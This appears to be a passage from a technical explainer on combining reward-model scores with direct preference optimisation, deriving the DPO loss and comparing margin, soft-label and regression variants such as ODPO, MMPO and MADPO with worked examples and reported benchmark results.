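# Combining reward-model scores with direct preference optimisation

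## Reward models, DPO and what a preference pair leaves out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that doesn't need a separate reward model. In RLHF, developers first train the reward model to give a response to a prompt a single number for quality, and then train the language model to score well on it.

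Many developers still use a reward model with DPO, although DPO was designed to work without one. They use the reward model to decide which of two responses is better, then run DPO on the result, which discards the size of the difference between the scores. Two responses that score 2.0 and 1.8 are nearly interchangeable, while two that score 2.0 and -1.0 are far apart, but DPO treats both pairs alike. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that include the scores in the training objective, as a margin, a regression target, a set of soft labels or an ordering over many responses. Most of these methods start from the same few lines of algebra, which relate a reward model's scores to a language model's probabilities.

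### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward-model training usually starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an expert one. A labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. To get from picks to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the score gap, the difference between the two scores:

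$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model itself is typically a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Training adjusts it so that the labellers' actual picks become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

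$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, at 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and -1.0. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, labellers pick A over B about 55% of the time and A over D about 95% of the time.

Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every gap unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the training loss also stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, $f(x)$, and no number of comparisons can distinguish equivalent functions. A's score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. It does not even show that A is a better answer to its prompt than a response scoring 1.0 is to some other prompt. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but that is only a convention. The comparisons do determine both the sign and the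 size of the gaps within a prompt. Doubling all four scores, for example, would raise the predicted rate for A over B from 55% to 60%, which enough labels would contradict.

### From scores to the DPO loss

In RLHF the next step is to train the language model against these scores. Researchers call the language model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it learned from, so the objective rewards high scores and charges for drifting away from the reference:

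$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y)\; -\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalises departure from the reference policy.

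This problem has an exact solution. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and write both terms under one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. To make it do so, divide it by the normalising constant, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$. The sum then becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $\log Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are the same. So the best policy is

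$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, and estimating it takes a lot of computation. This is one reason RLHF uses reinforcement learning.

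Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, whether or not anyone trained it against a reward model, and computing it takes only the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the response. The second term still contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another and it cancels:

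$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

At the optimum, the score gap on the left equals the implicit gap on the right, which is the difference between the two implicit rewards.

To illustrate this with simple numbers, suppose that A to D are the only possible responses, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%, and that $\beta = 1$.

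| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 47.8% | 0.65 |
| B | 1.8 | 25% | 39.1% | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 25% | 10.7% | -0.85 |
| D | -1.0 | 25% | 2.4% | -2.35 |

Each implicit reward is 1.35 below the score because $\log Z(x)$ is 1.35 here. The gaps are unchanged, at 0.2 between A and B and 3.0 between A and D.

The last step is to put the implicit gap into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score gap. That gives the DPO loss:

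$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. It is the reward model's own loss with the language model standing in for the reward model. Losing $Z(x)$ costs nothing, since comparisons never determined the part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one that some policy's implicit reward expresses exactly, so the substitution rules out no set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model could describe.

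### What one pair contributes

For a single pair, one step of DPO training raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, with a strength of $\beta$ times a weight:

$$\sigma\big(-\text{implicit gap}\big)$$

The weight approaches 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response well above the preferred one, and falls towards 0 as the policy learns to rank them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

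At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so all implicit rewards and the gaps between them are zero, and every pair gets the weight $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Pairs A-B and A-D get the same weight even though their score gaps are 0.2 and 3.0. The weights spread out later in training, but only because some pairs are easier for the policy to separate than others, and the scores play no part in the weighting.

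This omission matters less with human labels, because disagreement among labellers preserves information about the size of the score gap. If the score gap between A and B is 0.2 and a hundred people compare them, about 55 pick A, and the DPO loss over those hundred labels is lowest when the implicit gap is also 0.2. If the labels instead always favour the response with the higher reward-model score, A wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap.

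The simplest loss with a finite resting point comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who called their method identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

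Their $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. Multiplying the expression inside the brackets by $\beta$ gives the implicit gap minus one half, which is how the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it. The half arises because the derivation counts each labelled pair twice, once in each order, with a target of $1/\tau$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Swapping the order only flips the sign of the gap, so the best compromise is halfway between the two targets, at $1/(2\tau)$.

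With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO trains the policy until the winner's odds against the loser are $e^{5}$, or about 148, times what they were under the reference policy. This factor is the same whatever the reference odds were, so it does not guarantee that the winner ends up more probable than the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference policy favours the loser by more than this factor, the IPO loss can be zero while the ranking is still wrong.

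The target is also the same constant for every pair. IPO training moves the implicit gap towards 0.5 both for A-B, where the score gap is 0.2, and for A-D, where it is 3.0. If the scores are taken at face value, that target is too large for the first pair and far too small for the second. This is hardly a mistake, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had no scores to work with and were trying to do without the Bradley-Terry model. But IPO is a useful baseline because most of the method can be kept when the constant is replaced with a target that depends on the scores.

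### How developers build pairs from scores

The usual way to add a reward model to DPO changes the training data but not the loss. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes it as conventional practice. Practitioners sample several responses per prompt from the model, often five, and score them with a reward model. They then run DPO with the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, though some recipes draw the loser at random from the responses below the best one. Either way, each training example contains only the prompt, the winner and the loser. The scores are lost, along with anything the model could have learned from the unused responses.

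The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the recipe is still in use. For the Japanese project's latest models, the developers sampled four responses per prompt and had a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade each for helpfulness from 1 to 10. This judge followed written instructions, unlike a reward model trained on comparisons. The developers paired the best response with the worst, and kept a pair only if the best scored above 6 and the two were at least 2 points apart. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 150,000 pairs remained for each of two models, including a smaller set that the judge graded for safety. The developers then ran ordinary DPO, which treated a pair graded 10 and 3 the same as a pair graded 8 and 6. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar procedure that uses sixteen responses and a trained reward model,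 and discards a prompt only when all sixteen scores are identical.

In the running example, pairing the best response with the worst gives A-D. Picking the loser at random gives A-B a third of the time, and DPO then initially pushes B down relative to A as hard as it would have pushed D.

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the size of the score gap within a pair affects the result. They drew 200 responses per prompt, treated the scores as roughly normally distributed, and picked seven responses from each prompt, namely the best, the worst, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations either side of it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset. They then measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing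 a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a win rate of 48.18%. Pairing the same winner with a response only one standard deviation above the mean gave 34.63%, even though the labels in both datasets were correct according to the reward model's scores.

Wider gaps don't always give better results, though. Best-with-worst has the widest gaps available, but it scored about 3 points below the top setting, and its results tended to stagnate or decline as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. It also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. This is probably a minor concern for anyone planning to give wide gaps more influence. Xiao and colleagues responded by changing how they chose pairs, keeping the best of all the samples as the winner but taking the loser from a random five.

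A pair also leaves out the absolute level of quality. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, compares pairs with similar score gaps at different levels, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Training on pairs whose winner scored 8 or more beat training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less by 9.35 points overall. A reward model trained only on comparisons is poorly suited to measuring absolute quality because its scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. A judge grading on a fixed scale can measure it, and the LLM-jp cut-off at 6 uses this information.

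### Why bring the reward model back

DPO's appeal was that it needed no reward model, but adding one keeps most of the savings in computation. Most of the computation DPO avoids comes from reinforcement learning, which samples and scores responses inside the training loop. Scoring a fixed set of responses once, before training, takes little compute by comparison, and good reward models are free to download. Developers can also use them to label new responses from their own model without hiring annotators.

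Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add a theoretical reason. When every label is all-or-nothing, the best-fitting reward scores are infinite. In practice, developers regularise reward models, so the scores stay finite, and the resulting underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this effect.

A third reason would be that a separate reward model ranks responses more accurately than a DPO-trained policy's implicit reward. If the implicit reward were just as accurate, developers could use it and do without the separate model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training data, the two were equally accurate. On other chat and summarisation datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking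 the preferred response was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst. The researchers also ran two further rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model, with fresh responses each round. Its win rate on AlpacaEval reached 13.86% when an explicit reward model labelled the responses and 11.13% when the implicit reward did.

To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same data and loss, so that the two types differed only in how they computed the reward. They then tested the reward models on held-out examples from the training distribution, examples with different surface wording (for the chat models, paraphrases or translations of the same test responses), and examples from other domains.

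| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Other domains (maths, code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Other domains (chat, code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

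Explicit reward models are clearly more accurate than implicit ones when the wording changes. The proposed explanation is that an explicit reward model computes its score from an internal summary of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings have similar summaries, so raising the score of one tends to raise the others. An implicit reward is a sum over words or pieces of words, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In a deliberately simple experiment, models were trained to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, and then both kinds of statement were reworded. The explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

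They also tested a popular rival explanation, that the implicit reward does worse because the same network must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy on unseen examples but failed to produce a single correct one. This suggests that, at least in this task, a model can learn to recognise correct answers without being able to produce them.

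The third row of the table weakens the case for explicit reward models. When the models were trained on chat and tested on maths and code, the implicit reward was ahead by about 10 points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is therefore too broad in concluding that implicit rewards struggle to generalise under distribution shift. For DPO with a reward model, the rows on wording probably matter most, since the reward model usually scores new responses to familiar kinds of prompt. Developers have less reason to trust a chat reward model to score code.

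Newer evidence on wording and style supports the same conclusion. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for a particular style and tested whether reward models prefer the response that fits. The explicit reward model from the open Tulu 3 project chose correctly in 62.68% of pairs. The implicit reward of Tulu 3's DPO model, which is built on the same base model, chose correctly in 55.38%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and Li tested finished models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

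Neither figure is impressive. The best of the 24 scorers that Zhou and Li tried picked the right response out of four only 49.27% of the time. This kind of accuracy also measures only which response scores higher. A reward model could rank A, B, C and D perfectly and still be wrong that A and D are 3.0 apart. A method that trains on the gap itself would train that error into the policy.

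## ODPO and related methods: the score gap as a margin or weight

The most direct way to use a score gap in DPO is to subtract it inside the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) did this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO). They argued that annotators reject a toxic response far more firmly than they reject the weaker of two decent summaries, so training should separate the toxic response further from its preferred alternative.

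Write $h$ for the implicit gap between the winner and the loser, and $g$ for the score gap. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(h)$. The ODPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(h - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(g)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the offset, $f$ is an increasing function that rescales the gap, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the offset. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives DPO. If we add independent Gumbel noise to each implicit reward, the winner's noisy reward is higher with probability $\sigma(h)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. It is higher by more than $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(h - \Delta)$, which ODPO maximises.

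The derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(\Delta - h)$, so each training step pushes the two responses apart with a weight of $\sigma(\Delta - h)$, compared with $\sigma(-h)$ in DPO. At the start of training, $h$ is zero, so DPO gives both pair A-B and pair A-D a weight of 0.5. If the offset equals the score gap, pair A-B, with a gap of 0.2, starts with a weight of 0.55, and pair A-D, with a gap of 3.0, starts with 0.95.

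Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm for $f$, with $\alpha = 1$. The initial weight is then $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.17 for A-B and 0.75 for A-D. Because the logarithm of a gap below 1 is negative, A-B gets an offset of -1.6 and less weight than it would have under DPO.

### The offset is a threshold

In ODPO, the offset is a threshold that training tries to pass, rather than a target where training stops. The weight is 0.5 when $h$ reaches $\Delta$, then shrinks without reaching zero. On A-B with an offset of 0.2, training pushes as hard at $h = 0.2$ as DPO does at the start, and the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. If labellers prefer A only 55% of the time, the right implicit gap is 0.2, and ODPO overshoots it just as DPO does. The later Rating DPO has a loss of the same form, but it combines the scores with separately recorded preferences.

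The offset does affect the difference between the pairs' implicit gaps. If training could change each pair's gap independently, the gaps for A-B and A-D would grow without limit at the same rate under DPO. Under ODPO, both would still grow without limit, but the A-D gap would become larger than the A-B gap, and the difference would approach 2.8, the difference between the two offsets. This difference reflects the scores, while the size of each gap depends on how long training lasts. This holds only loosely in a real model, because the pairs share parameters.

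### What ODPO achieved in 2024

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on models that were already old at the time. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model and two sampled responses per prompt. They trained with 14 values of beta, sampled twice from each resulting model, and plotted the average probability of positive sentiment against the KL divergence from the starting model. A point is on the Pareto front if no other point has both a higher probability of positive sentiment and a lower divergence. ODPO produced 100% of the points on the front with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000.

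The rewards in this experiment ranged from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, so their pair had an initial weight of a third or less. Pairs with opposite sentiments started between 0.5 and 0.67, little more than the 0.5 that every pair starts with under DPO. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from training less on pairs with similar rewards, even though Amini and colleagues present the method as requiring a larger margin for pairs with a clear preference.

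In the second experiment, GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained to produce less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. Every point on the Pareto front came from ODPO at those sizes, but its share fell to 57% with 10,000 pairs. This suggests the offset helps most when data is scarce.

The third experiment is closer to ordinary preference training, and its results are weaker. Amini and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, basing the margin on the logarithm of the difference between human ratings on a 7-point scale. GPT-4 then compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above 50%.

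They also compared three scaling functions on the film reviews, and all three beat DPO. Models trained with the logarithm of the gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the unscaled gap needed a divergence of around 1 to reach the same reward. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 tended to increase both the reward and the divergence.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the best scaling can depend on the task. A difference of 1 on a 7-point scale is not equivalent to a difference of 1 in a classifier's output. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by collecting judgements about which of two preferences is stronger and inferring the margins from them. One version of the method generated better responses than DPO with fixed or score-derived margins. Another was better at telling good responses from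 bad ones in familiar domains, but its own responses were worse.

### MMPO turns the gap into a soft label

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's logistic function and changed the label. DPO implicitly assumes that labellers would choose the winner every time. Their method, MMPO, uses the Bradley-Terry model to replace that certainty with a probability based on the score gap:

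$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMPO}} = -p \log \sigma(h) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-h), \qquad p = \sigma(k g)$$

The constant $k$ converts the scores into the units of the Bradley-Terry model. With $k = 1$, the pair A-B gets the label 0.55 and the pair A-D gets 0.95, the proportions that a large group of labellers would produce. When $k$ is very large, the loss approaches the DPO loss.

The derivative is $\sigma(h) - p$, which is zero when $h = kg$, so MMPO has a target for the implicit gap. Training pushes A-B's implicit gap up to 0.2 and pushes it back down if it overshoots. Methods that apply a squared loss to the difference between the implicit gap and the score gap have the same kind of target. MMPO's initial weights are more spread out than ODPO's, at 0.05 for A-B and 0.45 for A-D, because a label close to 50% gives the policy almost nothing to learn. MMPO's main weakness is that it hardly distinguishes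 between large score gaps in practice, since gaps of 5 and 8 produce labels of 99.3% and 99.97%.

Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. UltraFeedback contains responses that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. SHP contains Reddit answers, which they scored by net votes. They evaluated the models on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

| Model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
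|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are slight on UltraFeedback but much larger on SHP, where DPO made the 7B model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make it more useful to know which ones are weak. They also sampled the SHP pairs evenly across score differences, so the dataset contained many close pairs.

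They then used the policies' implicit rewards to pick the better response on RewardBench, a test for reward models. The 7B model averaged 75.6 with MMPO and 73.0 with DPO, but MMPO scored lower on safety prompts (71.1 against DPO's 73.7).

### Should close pairs count for less or for more?

ODPO and MMPO both give close pairs less influence than clear ones. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, does the opposite. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

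$$w(g) = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for pairs with a small gap and below 1 for pairs with a large one, and it changes smoothly around a chosen cut-off. $g$ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, so it is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. If it disagrees by more than the cut-off, Rho sets $w$ to 1, because the weights on such pairs could otherwise become extremely large. In a test that reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large gaps, gradients spiked by orders of magnitude without this cap but stayed close to DPO's with it.

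Suppose that $c$ is 4 for A-B and 0.25 for A-D. The table compares the resulting initial weights with those of the other methods.

| Method | A-B | A-D | Implicit gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap | 0.55 | 0.95 | None |
| ODPO, offset equal to the log of the gap | 0.17 | 0.75 | None |
| MMPO, $k = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 3.0 |
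| MADPO | 0.63 | 0.36 | None, if the higher-scoring response always wins |

Rho proves that MADPO has a finite target for close pairs, $c$ times the score gap, but the proof averages over labels in both directions. Suppose a hundred people compare A and B, and 55 choose A. MADPO multiplies the loss on those 55 labels by 1.25 and the loss on the other 45 by 0.69. The effective split becomes 69 to 31, and the implicit gap that minimises the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If a reward model supplies the labels instead, every label favours A. The weight then only scales the gradient for that pair, and the loss again has no minimum.

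The case for amplifying close pairs starts from earlier work on β-DPO, a method that adjusts beta for each batch of pairs. Its developers found that pairs with large gaps did best with a high beta, which keeps the policy near the reference, and that pairs with small gaps needed a low one. Rho's explanation is that models overfit to obvious preferences, while subtle ones are more informative.

Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 97,712 human-labelled pairs. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, with each pair of summaries presented in both orders. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from amplifying close pairs. Against the starting model, the net win rate was 42 to 45 points for DPO, 48 to 52 for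 a version of MADPO that only reduced the weight of clear pairs, and 80 to 83 for a version that only amplified close pairs.

These differences are large, but they come from one model and one task. Amplification also has much the same effect as lowering beta for the amplified pairs, and Rho searched no lower than 0.01 for any method, so some of the advantage over DPO may come from more aggressive training in general. The definition of a close pair is also surprisingly broad, at least in the test with reversed labels, where the cut-off was a gap of 7. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 99.9% agreement at that gap. The reward model had trained on the same pairs it scored, which probably inflated the gaps.

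Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, take the opposite view from β-DPO, although three of them also worked on it. They argue that a small gap may mean the label is wrong, and that a model trained hard on such pairs fits the noise. Their method, γ-PO, subtracts a margin inside the logistic function as ODPO does, but the margin comes from the policy's own implicit reward gap. The reward model only picks the best and worst of five responses.

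γ-PO starts from a fixed average margin and redistributes it among the pairs in the current batch and a queue of recent ones. Pairs that the policy already separates well get a larger margin, and pairs that it separates poorly get a smaller one. A penalty keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. The risk is that the policy's implicit gap measures what it has learned so far. A pair with a clear winner looks ambiguous if the policy hasn't learned to rank it yet, and γ-PO then reduces the margin on a correct label.

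Sun and colleagues compared γ-PO with β-DPO. Each figure below is the mean of two win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with 500 prompts.

| Model | DPO | β-DPO | DPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 |

γ-PO wins on three of the four models, though the lead on Mistral is tiny. It also improved SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and uses the same margin for every pair, by between 2 and 6 points. When Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, SimPO with γ-PO averaged 24.7 and plain SimPO 23.1. SimPO with β-DPO's adjustments was close behind at 24.4, so the evidence for special robustness to noise is thin.

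In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) also treat a small gap as a sign of noise, and aim to remove many small-gap pairs before training. They then add a term to the loss that pushes apart the two responses in each remaining pair whose gap is below the median.

These results don't settle the disagreement, because Rho and Sun and colleagues used different tasks and different kinds of gap, and neither included ODPO among the baselines. The answer probably depends on where the labels come from. With human labels, MADPO shifts weight on close pairs towards the labels that agree with the reward model, which may remove noise. Reward-model labels already agree with the reward model, so there is no such noise to remove. Amplifying close pairs then amplifies the reward model's errors, because it is least reliable at picking the better response when the gap is small. Rho's experiments used only human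 labels, so they don't test this case. For pairs built from scores, ODPO's greater emphasis on large gaps looks safer. It also fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that pairing a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one gave a much better model than pairing it with another good one.

### Putting the score in the prompt

A score gap leaves out how high the scores are. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this information without changing DPO's loss. They add an instruction to each prompt asking for a response with a particular score, and turn each pair into two training examples. If a judge rated the responses 9 and 8, the first is preferred when the prompt requests a 9, and the second is preferred when it requests an 8. After training, they always request the maximum score, such as 10.

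Under plain DPO, a policy trained on this pair alone would learn never to produce the response rated 8, although it is nearly as good as the preferred one. DPO can also reinforce bad responses. If responses rated 9 and 1 are each preferred to one rated 0, the DPO loss does not favour the 9 over the 1. When the prompt includes the score, the model learns each response as an example of that score.

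Zhang and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2-7B's length-controlled win rate was 20.9% before training, 21.5% after DPO and 31.2% after DPO on the augmented data. For Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding figures were 49.2%, 50.7% and 59.3%. The extra examples don't explain the gains from augmentation, since augmenting only half of the pairs and dropping the rest still gave 29.6% for Qwen and 53.1% for Gemma. Requesting a score of 8 or 6 from the trained Qwen model lowered its win rate to 28.7% and 25.6% respectively, so it had at least partly learned to match the quality of its responses to the requested score.

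It is less clear how much the judge's ratings contributed. Zhang and colleagues also used the implicit rewards of the model trained with ordinary DPO as the scores. Training on those gave 32.6%, slightly more than training on the judge's ratings, although the DPO model had learned only from which response won. The method still ignores the size of the gap, because a pair rated 9 and 8 has the same loss as a pair rated 9 and 1. Because it relies on absolute scores, it suits a judge with a fixed scale better than a reward model trained on comparisons.

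### Margins based on meaning

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, set the margin by how much the two responses differ in meaning. Their method, SA-DPO, has the same loss as ODPO, but the offset is a constant times the distance between the responses. One option for the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This option needs no reward-model scores. Mohri and Zhong also list a reward model's score gap as a possible distance, which would give ODPO with an unscaled gap.

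Mohri and Zhong argue that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. For example, suppose no available model can separate two near-synonymous responses by more than a tiny amount. A model that gives both the same implicit reward has almost the lowest achievable loss on that pair, but it has not ranked them, which counts as an error in their proof. They show that a margin gives a bound on ranking errors. They scale the margin by the distance between the responses because a large fixed margin would force the model to give near-synonyms very different implicit rewards.

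The theory supports SA-DPO less than it first appears to. The bound includes an extra term for margins the model cannot reach. For the near-synonyms in the counterexample, that term is close to 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound is uninformative there too. In addition, the guarantee for distance-based margins applies to a modified loss, which divides each pair's loss by its value when the implicit rewards are tied. With margins of 0.2 and 3.0, the division changes the initial weights from 0.55 and 0.95 to 0.69 and 0.31, so close pairs get more weight than distant ones, as in MADPO.

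In experiments on UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, SA-DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO. But on some tasks, a difference in meaning is a poor substitute for a difference in quality. SA-DPO gives a large margin to two good poems on different subjects, even though they may be equally good. If two proofs differ by one sign and only one is correct, they get a small margin. An accurate reward model would give the proofs a large margin and the poems a small one.

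## Reward-model distillation and REBEL: the score gap as a regression target

When a reward model supplies one label per pair, no finite implicit gap minimises the DPO loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that some policies that minimise the loss almost never produce the preferred responses. To fix this, they drop the labels and use a squared-error loss to train the implicit gap to equal the score gap.

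### DPO's degenerate optima

The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

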